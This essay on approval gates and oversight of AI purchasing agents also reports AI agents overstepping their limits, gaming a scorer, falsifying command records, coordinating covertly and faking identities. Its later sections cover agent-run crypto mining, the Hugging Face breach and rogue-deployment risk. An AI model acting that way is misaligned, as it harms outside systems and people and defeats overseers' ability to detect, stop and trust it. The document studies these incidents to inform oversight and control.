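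The law firm writing on Mondaq recommends this kind of pause for unusual merchants, unusual amounts and new ways of paying. It says a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough evidence, because the record must show what the customer reviewed and when.

Frequent approval requests make careful reading less likely, as frequent false alarms do. If almost every request is fine, someone who approves them all without looking saves a lot of effort and is rarely wrong.

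Reports on actual behaviour suggest that people grant permissions freely, but with some care. In a large user study of data sharing, about 95% of participants let a simulated assistant share some data automatically, and about 90% at least once shared information that the task didn't need, according to Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* (2025). About 56% chose automatic sharing for entertainment tasks, but only 22% did for finance. When the assistant asked for clearly irrelevant data, the share of users who chose "share always" fell from about 83% to 74%.

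People seem to control agents less closely as they gain experience with them. Anthropic reports that experienced users of its coding agent, Claude Code, are more likely than new users to let it work freely. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The data don't show whether users learned from experience that they could trust the agent or grew tired of checking.

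### People who wrote their own rules

Letting people decide in advance can reduce the number of requests. Yan tested this on August 4 and 5, 2026, with 121 US residents who didn't work in software, and analysed the results of 113. Participants supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the day's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

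The first group (34 people) had to approve or deny every action. The second (44 people) saw only the ten actions that a model had not allowed in an earlier review. The third (35 people) first wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The people with their own rules stopped the smallest share of unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with 54% in the group with the model and 60% in the group that decided everything. Yan estimates an adjusted difference of 20 percentage points from the group that decided everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The 14.5-point difference from the model group was not statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

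Most of the rules didn't decide anything. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Then, when the assistant asked, they usually agreed. The table gives the share who approved each unrequested action when they saw a request for it:

| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Model decided what to ask | Own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
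| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column could overstate the difference, because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so received no request. But even if we count every action that produced no request as a refusal, the people with their own rules approved 133 of 245, or 54%, which is still well above 40%.

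The people who got the most requests approved the smallest share of the unrequested actions, which fatigue alone doesn't explain. Perhaps people with written rules felt the rules already protected them, though the study can't show this. The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Someone who sees one bad request a month would probably be less attentive.

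Some approvals may not have been mistakes. A user who likes the idea of $12 travel insurance is free to buy it, and their approval authorises the purchase. No real money was at stake. Late in the study, Yan also assigned new participants only to the group with rules, so assignment wasn't fully random.

The model's decisions may be the most useful result for a firm. It sent all seven unrequested actions and three necessary ones to the users, who approved almost half of the seven. If the software had refused all ten, it would have stopped every unrequested action but also blocked the three necessary ones. One model's decisions on 18 scripted actions are limited evidence, but they suggest that where a limit is clear, a firm should let software refuse by default and make any exceptions deliberately.

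### Agreeing with the agent 86% of the time

The agent's own advice can also weaken an approval gate. In a randomised trial, professional analysts went along with the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). The original paper is *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin.

In the trial, 50 analysts used Claude Code to study whether a fictional farmers' cooperative should keep an advisory programme. They made four choices about the analysis, each between two defensible options, and then a recommendation. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know that it had an assigned preference. If the agent had not influenced them, they would have agreed with it about half the time.

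Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had stated a view before the agent gave its own switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts supported this, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. With 50 people, a difference of that size could be chance.

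The trial had no approval requests and neither option was ever wrong, so it doesn't show that a reviewer would accept an $18,000 lease despite a $10,000 limit because the agent argued for it. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes two other limits that Anthropic acknowledged: there was only one task, and the researchers deliberately made the agents take sides. But many purchases do involve judgment, such as whether a substitute toner is good enough or overnight delivery is worth the premium, and a reviewer who reads only the agent's explanation of them may add very little. The facts in an approval request should therefore come from the contract and the ledger, and the agent's case for the purchase should be kept separate.

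### Records that the other side can check

A seller could still stop an order that gets past the firm's own controls if it could see what the agent was allowed to do, but at present it often can't. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. This leaves three accurate but unconnected records: the shop's valid order from the user's account, the payment service's charge, and the instruction not to buy, which only the agent's provider has.

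Luitel describes how the companies could connect them. The provider would turn the request into a rule, show it to the user for approval and sign it digitally. A reference number for the task would then travel with every step, and the shop would check the signed rule before completing the sale. In the shirt example, the shop would refuse. Several existing systems provide parts of this:

| System | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
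| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Which limits the user approved and what information each party received | Who bears the loss, and how long each company must keep its records |
| Visa's rules for agent payments | That a registered provider verified the user's instruction, applied matching controls and kept records | Whether the agent exceeded its authority, which the customer can still claim against the provider |
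| Legal Context Protocol | Which terms the merchant offered and what the agent agreed to | Whether the user wanted the choices that the agent made without asking |

The Legal Context Protocol also acts as an approval gate, holding expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off, according to PYMNTS. But an agent with a $3,000 holiday budget might choose a non-refundable fare, add insurance and split the trip into several charges. If none of these is large enough to trigger the hold, the user will learn what the agent agreed to only afterwards, from the record. Some retailers, including Target, already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own.

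For our firm, the main benefit of such a record could be legal. If the order included the $10,000 limit in a form the supplier could verify, the supplier would have trouble arguing that it believed the agent could sign for $18,000. The supplier would also learn that the order exceeded the limit before it set a machine aside.

However, a signed record proves that the user approved certain words, but not what the user meant by them. Signing the words "orders of up to $10,000" protects them from tampering but leaves them ambiguous. The record would have to say that the limit applies to the total value of each contract. A supplier may also ignore a limit it can see, since refusing the order means losing a sale. The record then helps the firm only in the dispute that follows.

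### Buying time after the order

A hold keeps an order from taking effect for a set time. A cooling-off period lets the order take effect but allows the buyer to cancel it. Both give a slow reviewer more time, even when the agent accepts within a second.

The length of a hold matters less than whether anyone is working while it runs. If the supplier held the server lease for 24 hours, the hold would end at 18:00 on Saturday, before anyone at the firm had looked. A hold until noon on the next working day would leave three hours after the Monday review. The two sides also have to agree what happens if nobody responds. If the order goes through, the hold protects only firms that check. If the order lapses, the firm is safe but loses good deals whenever the reviewer is ill.

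These delays cost sellers money. A supplier that keeps a server free over the weekend may turn away another customer, so it will probably charge more or refuse to offer a hold. Buyers also lose money when prices rise during the delay, as air fares often do. Cancellation rights cost sellers less for standard goods that they can resell than for perishable or custom-made ones.

Escrow also costs the seller money, because a third party holds the buyer's payment until the seller meets a condition. A seller with $100,000 in monthly sales that waits 14 days for each payment has about $47,000 tied up at any time. At 8% interest, that costs about $3,700 a year, or 0.3% of sales, which is small for most businesses but noticeable for a shop with thin margins.

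Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, describes a more elaborate scheme, the Agentic Risk Standard, which researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two smaller companies published in April. For ordinary work such as writing a report, the provider's fee stays in escrow until someone has verified the result. If the agent needs access to the user's money, for instance to convert $10,000 to Canadian dollars, the provider must first post collateral. An underwriter can also promise, for a premium, to repay the user if the agent fails.

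Escrow protects better against sellers who don't deliver than against agents that overreach. Fowler's eggs arrived, so an escrow service that checked only for delivery would have paid the shop. To catch the overreach, the service would have to compare the purchase with the user's instructions, which requires the kind of record Luitel describes. Escrow also holds back only the money placed in it, so the firm would still owe the rest of the lease.

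Insurance could cover unauthorized purchases directly, but the insurer has to know how often agents make them. The researchers expect accurate pricing to be the main difficulty. Little is known about breach rates in ordinary use, so early premiums are likely to be either high or inaccurate.

### What regulators ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to making approval gates and stop buttons a legal duty. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely, though the article sets no deadline in minutes or hours. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, which may be difficult if experts can't tell how much an agent has influenced them.

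These duties are not yet in force. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. They add that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The high-risk category covers safety components and listed uses such as education and the administration of justice, so an agent that orders office equipment would probably fall outside it. They also consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

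FINRA, the industry body that oversees US stockbrokers, tells firms in its 2026 oversight report to look closely at agents that may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority", according to Lichtenberg. It also tells them to develop procedures for false output from AI models.

The US standards agency NIST published a draft paper in February 2026 on how an agent can prove its identity and authority. The first stage of this work covers only agents that operate inside an organisation. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, such as an unknown customer's agent that places an order with a shop. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July, would generally require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. But Luitel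 notes that the bill doesn't expressly require records that connect the user, the shop and the payment service.

### When control costs more than it saves

All these checks could defeat the purpose of having an agent, because people delegate shopping so that they don't have to think about it. The law firm on Mondaq acknowledges that asking users to approve the terms of every purchase would reduce the risk but make the product less attractive.

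Agents spend much more time waiting for approval than people spend reading requests. In Yan's study, people who approved everything spent about eight seconds on each action, or a little over two minutes for the whole day. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle until a person responds. Without the waits, the same work could finish up to five times as fast. A firm that keeps its approval gates while its competitors remove theirs may fall behind.

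Pistillo and colleagues estimate from published figures that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them. They argue that at this volume, reviewers must either approve work they haven't properly examined or hand the review to more AI agents.

The best reply is that a firm doesn't need a gate for every action. If the ledger keeps the total within bounds and most purchases are returnable, the firm can reserve human approval for acts that are large or hard to undo. A check is worth making when

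chance of a breach × chance that the reviewer stops it × loss that the firm couldn't recover > cost of the check

Suppose that one order in 1,000 is a breach, the reviewer stops 60% of the breaches she sees, and each check costs $5 in time and delay. A check is then worth making if a breach could lose the firm more than about $8,300. If she stops only a third, the threshold rises to about $15,000. The potential loss on the server lease is above both figures if the firm can't cancel it. A $200 order of returnable toner is far below them, and checking it would also make her less attentive to the lease.

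The figures are invented. A firm whose agent makes more mistakes should set a lower threshold. The rule works badly for losses without a price, such as a stranger learning a user's address, so acts that risk them need a separate list. The firm should write that list before the agent starts work, because most of the people in Yan's study who put off such decisions later approved what the assistant proposed.

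## Could such a breach become catastrophic?

However late the reviewer finds the server lease, the firm owes no more than $18,000, and hardly anyone outside the firm is affected. A breach would have to differ from this one to endanger many people.

A breach might become catastrophic if the agent acquires things that help it acquire more. A server that stores invoices wouldn't help it do this, but computing power to run more copies of itself could, and so could money, accounts, or help from other agents or hired people. Many agents might also exceed their limits at once, since copies of the same model tend to react alike to the same situation. Or an agent might do something that society can't reverse. For example, if an agent at an AI company published the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers needed to run it), nobody could recall the copies.

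### Why doubling changes the deadline

Suppose an agent has $1,000 worth of computing power that it shouldn't have. The table compares an agent that adds another $1,000 worth each day with one that doubles its holdings daily.

| Found after | Steady growth | Daily doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 7 days | $8,000 | $128,000 |
| 14 days | $15,000 | $16.4 million |
| 20 days | $21,000 | $1.05 billion |

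A daily check finds twice the starting amount in both cases. A weekly check finds eight times the starting amount if growth is steady and 128 times if it doubles. The general formula for the second case is:

holdings when found = starting holdings × 2^(detection delay ÷ doubling time)

If losses grow by the same amount each day, a firm that can tolerate ten times the loss has about ten times as long to catch the breach, but if losses double daily, it gains only 3.3 days.

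An incomplete shutdown also achieves less against the doubling agent. If the firm removes 90% of the holdings on day 7, the doubling agent needs 3.3 days to regain them, compared with about a week for the steadily growing agent.

An agent's holdings grow only if they earn more than they cost. If an agent spends $100 renting computers, earns $90 with them, and keeps reinvesting at that rate, it has $35 left after ten rounds. If it earns $110 instead, it ends up with $259. To double its holdings daily, it would have to earn 100% a day after costs, which almost no lawful business does. An agent that uses someone else's computers while the owner pays the bill can profit from even a very poor business.

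### ROME and the cryptocurrency

In *Let It Flow* (2025), researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba reported something like this from the training of ROME, an agent that writes software. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers, some of which looked like cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital coins by performing calculations. The researchers first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. But the alerts returned over several runs, and their timing matched episodes in which the agent was running code. They concluded that the agent had diverted processors from training to mining without being instructed to. It had also opened a connection to an outside computer.

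Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) points out that cryptocurrency could give agents a way to hold funds, draft contracts and set up businesses. However, the researchers' account of the mining gives no amounts or durations and doesn't identify who received any coins. It also doesn't describe the agent using coins to get more processors, so it isn't evidence of compounding growth.

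The agent may not have planned the mining. A commenter on *sfv's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, suggests that it might have installed a malicious software package. The outside connection would be very useful to an attacker but nearly useless to an agent already working inside Alibaba's cloud. The matching times don't rule this out, because installing a package also involves running code. The researchers say their logs show the agent starting the relevant steps itself, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing the commands.

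It isn't certain that the agent was ROME. The paper describes the episode in its section on preparing training data, some of which came from other models, including Claude. But it also places the behaviour in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, which suggests the agent was ROME.

### What the agents got from Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is much better documented, because outside investigators could read the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a dated account of what followed:

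| Dates | What the agents gained | What people knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 12 to June 26 | A place to leave messages for each other, then internet access, then administrator rights on an internal OpenAI service | An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May |
| July 4 to 8 | A new message board and renewed internet access | The agents' activity had caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the old board, but those in charge didn't know what the board meant |
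| July 10 to 13 | 14 Hugging Face credentials, control of dozens of its servers and some private data | Hugging Face noticed the attack and cut off access on July 13 |
| July 13 to 19 | Administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An OpenAI security alert on July 19 started an investigation |

OpenAI's alert came 68 days after the first message. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an earlier alert, in June, didn't stop the evaluation. So the detection delay, as defined earlier, depends on whether the team that saw the activity in May had the power to stop it. If it did, the problem was more a failure to act on signals than a lack of them.

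Hugging Face was faster and, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It published a notice on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether the attack had affected its own data, writes Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20.

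OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour between July 7 and 13. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share used the board. But among 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined the attack.

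More than 50 agents found the board within hours of its first message, and the total reached about 1,200 by July 13. The number doubled between four and five times in five days, close to the daily doubling in the example. The cause was different, though, because the agents on the board were recruiting others that OpenAI had already started, and OpenAI launched further batches on July 10 and 11. The activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply when many runs ended around July 12, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR doesn't know why the runs ended.

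The agents gained access, information and help from each other. OpenAI's account doesn't mention money, and OpenAI told METR it had not seen them successfully create any Hugging Face accounts. Their aim was also narrow. They mostly tried to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

### The German wiki

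Other OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a German-language coding site, as a message board from mid-May. They reportedly made over 15,000 edits (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). The Nightingale collective, a group of outside researchers, published the evidence in early September, weeks after OpenAI learned of the episode. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it considered it similar to misbehaviour already reported.

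The public therefore learned of the activity more than three months after it began. The researchers soon found traces of it on at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). These agents had permission to browse the web, so they hadn't escaped from anything. They acquired fairly minor things: places to write, answers from other agents, and access keys that people had left exposed online. They used some of the keys to download public crime statistics from an FBI website.

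Hardly anyone had a reason to look because so little was at stake. Nobody is billed for 15,000 edits to an obscure wiki, and a website owner who notices strange text might take it for spam. If agents acquired something more dangerous in equally small pieces, months might also pass before anyone saw the pattern.

### Could agents survive a serious effort to stop them?

METR had considered this question before either episode became public. In February and March 2026, it studied whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. Such agents might, for example, try to acquire more computing power, as the interviewer Wiblin suggests.

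METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it very robust. METR's list of incidents describes surviving a high-priority shutdown effort as "well beyond" the abilities METR had observed. The agents also couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, according to Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026).

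The companies could redact their own information or leave the study silently, and METR says it left out a few unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

The Hugging Face attack suggests that agents can now cooperate on a much larger scale than "small" implies, but it doesn't show that they can survive a shutdown. Hugging Face cut them off within days, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day of its July 19 alert. However, the agents' main aim wasn't to stay running, so the attack was a weak test of whether they could. METR also didn't examine what happened inside OpenAI's systems after July 13, when agents gained control of a research cluster. Such control could make a shutdown harder.

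The evidence on concealment has changed more. METR's list had included no agent that effectively erased its traces, but in the Hugging Face attack, at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained a false record of a command or its result. METR saw only small tests of this technique but couldn't rule out that it had missed more sophisticated uses. The agents falsified records to deceive an automated scorer, but such records could also mislead a human investigator.

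METR's judgment is also going out of date quickly. In a November report on Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. At twice the old pace, the nine months since March would bring about as much progress as a year and a half did before. METR tentatively planned to repeat its risk assessment in late 2026. Until it does, "well beyond" describes the agents of last winter, and the gap is probably smaller now.

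### Decisions that AI companies might keep for people

An AI company already has computing power, so an agent working inside it doesn't need to buy any. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. If 1% of them began working on something the company hadn't approved and recruited others, the group would have to double fewer than seven times to include them all.

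Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, want companies to disclose which decisions they will never delegate to agents. They don't propose a final list, but they give examples. The table shows what a company could still do if it discovered such a decision late:

| Decision made by an agent | What the company could still do |
| --- | --- |
| Start a very large training run | Stop it, but not recover the computing time |
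| Use a particular model as the basis for the next one | Go back to an older model, if it realises that the newer ones inherited a fault |
| Weaken the monitoring of other agents | Restore it, but perhaps never learn what happened in the meantime |
| Release a model to the public | Withdraw access if it hosts the model itself, but not if it has published the weights |
| Shut down agents or a training run | Usually restart them |

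For now, people make the most consequential of these decisions, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research, but hasn't said which ones. The share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task while people supervise it and approve the result. Anthropic says Claude doesn't work fully autonomously in any part of the work the company measured.

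OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases automatically. A company could do this and still keep people in control by letting software stop an agent but requiring a person to restart it, since a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart. This would work only if the agents can't use the same software to stop their monitors.

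Speed matters because an agent's holdings could multiply before anyone stops it. In another incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If the agent's holdings had doubled daily, they would have grown by about 8% in that time. If they had doubled hourly, which is more plausible for copies of software than for purchases, they would have grown sevenfold.

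A written list of decisions reserved for people also isn't enough if agents can mistake each other's messages for permission. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent paused because it recognised that it had no authority to run code on the company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, but a company still needs a system that checks whether a person made each reserved decision. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest testing human approvers by planting flawed proposals and counting how many they reject.

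### Would anything stop the growth early?

Payment systems are probably the strongest limit on an agent that has to pay for what it uses. Suppose it rents one server at $50 an hour and doubles the number daily. After a week it has 128 servers and owes $6,400 an hour. After two weeks it has 16,384 and owes about $819,000 an hour. A card limit, a cloud company's quota or an unpaid invoice would almost certainly end this within days. Chips and electricity are also limited, and hiring people takes time, so the doubling would slow down even if the money didn't run out.

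Better monitoring may stop other breaches early too. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure dropped more than a hundredfold in some cases.

Several experts in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* also thought that better isolation or monitoring could have limited the attack. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejects the word "rogue" because the agent cheated while trying to complete its assigned task. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, thinks the word fits, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Their disagreement matters less to the size of the danger than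 it seems, because an agent can do just as much damage in pursuit of a test score as in pursuit of power, though it might be more willing to stop once it has the score.

The strongest reason to worry is that the most dangerous acquisitions may not involve a payment. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which an agent with harmful aims influences the training or testing of its successor. The successor is more capable, has similar aims and can do the same to the next model. No bank or supplier is involved, and the company has already paid for the computers. Reviewers could also have trouble keeping up with alerts. At Anthropic's usual rate of about 50 reviews a week, 5,000 alerts from one incident would take almost two years to clear. Reviewers could probably work much faster in an emergency, but perhaps not fast enough.

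Suppliers and other outsiders are also an unreliable defence. A cloud company notices an unpaid bill but has little reason to question one paid on time. If the 16,384 servers were spread across 1,000 accounts, each account would have only about 16. Identity checks might stop the agent from getting that many accounts, but agents have already deceived people about who they are. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several identities and used them to persuade a real person to approve malicious code. After someone else raised the alarm, the agent considered adopting another identity.

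An ordinary purchasing agent is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by overspending, because its purchases would probably hit a limit first. None of these episodes shows an agent paying for its own growth. A loss of control seems more plausible at an AI company, where an agent may already have access to large amounts of computing power and could help shape the next model. It could also begin with agents breaking into other people's systems, as agents did at Hugging Face.

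Hobbhahn thinks OpenAI was lucky that its agents attacked another AI company and not ordinary people. Hugging Face had the expertise to detect the attack and end it within two days. From May to July, the agents that used the German wiki also made almost 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built.
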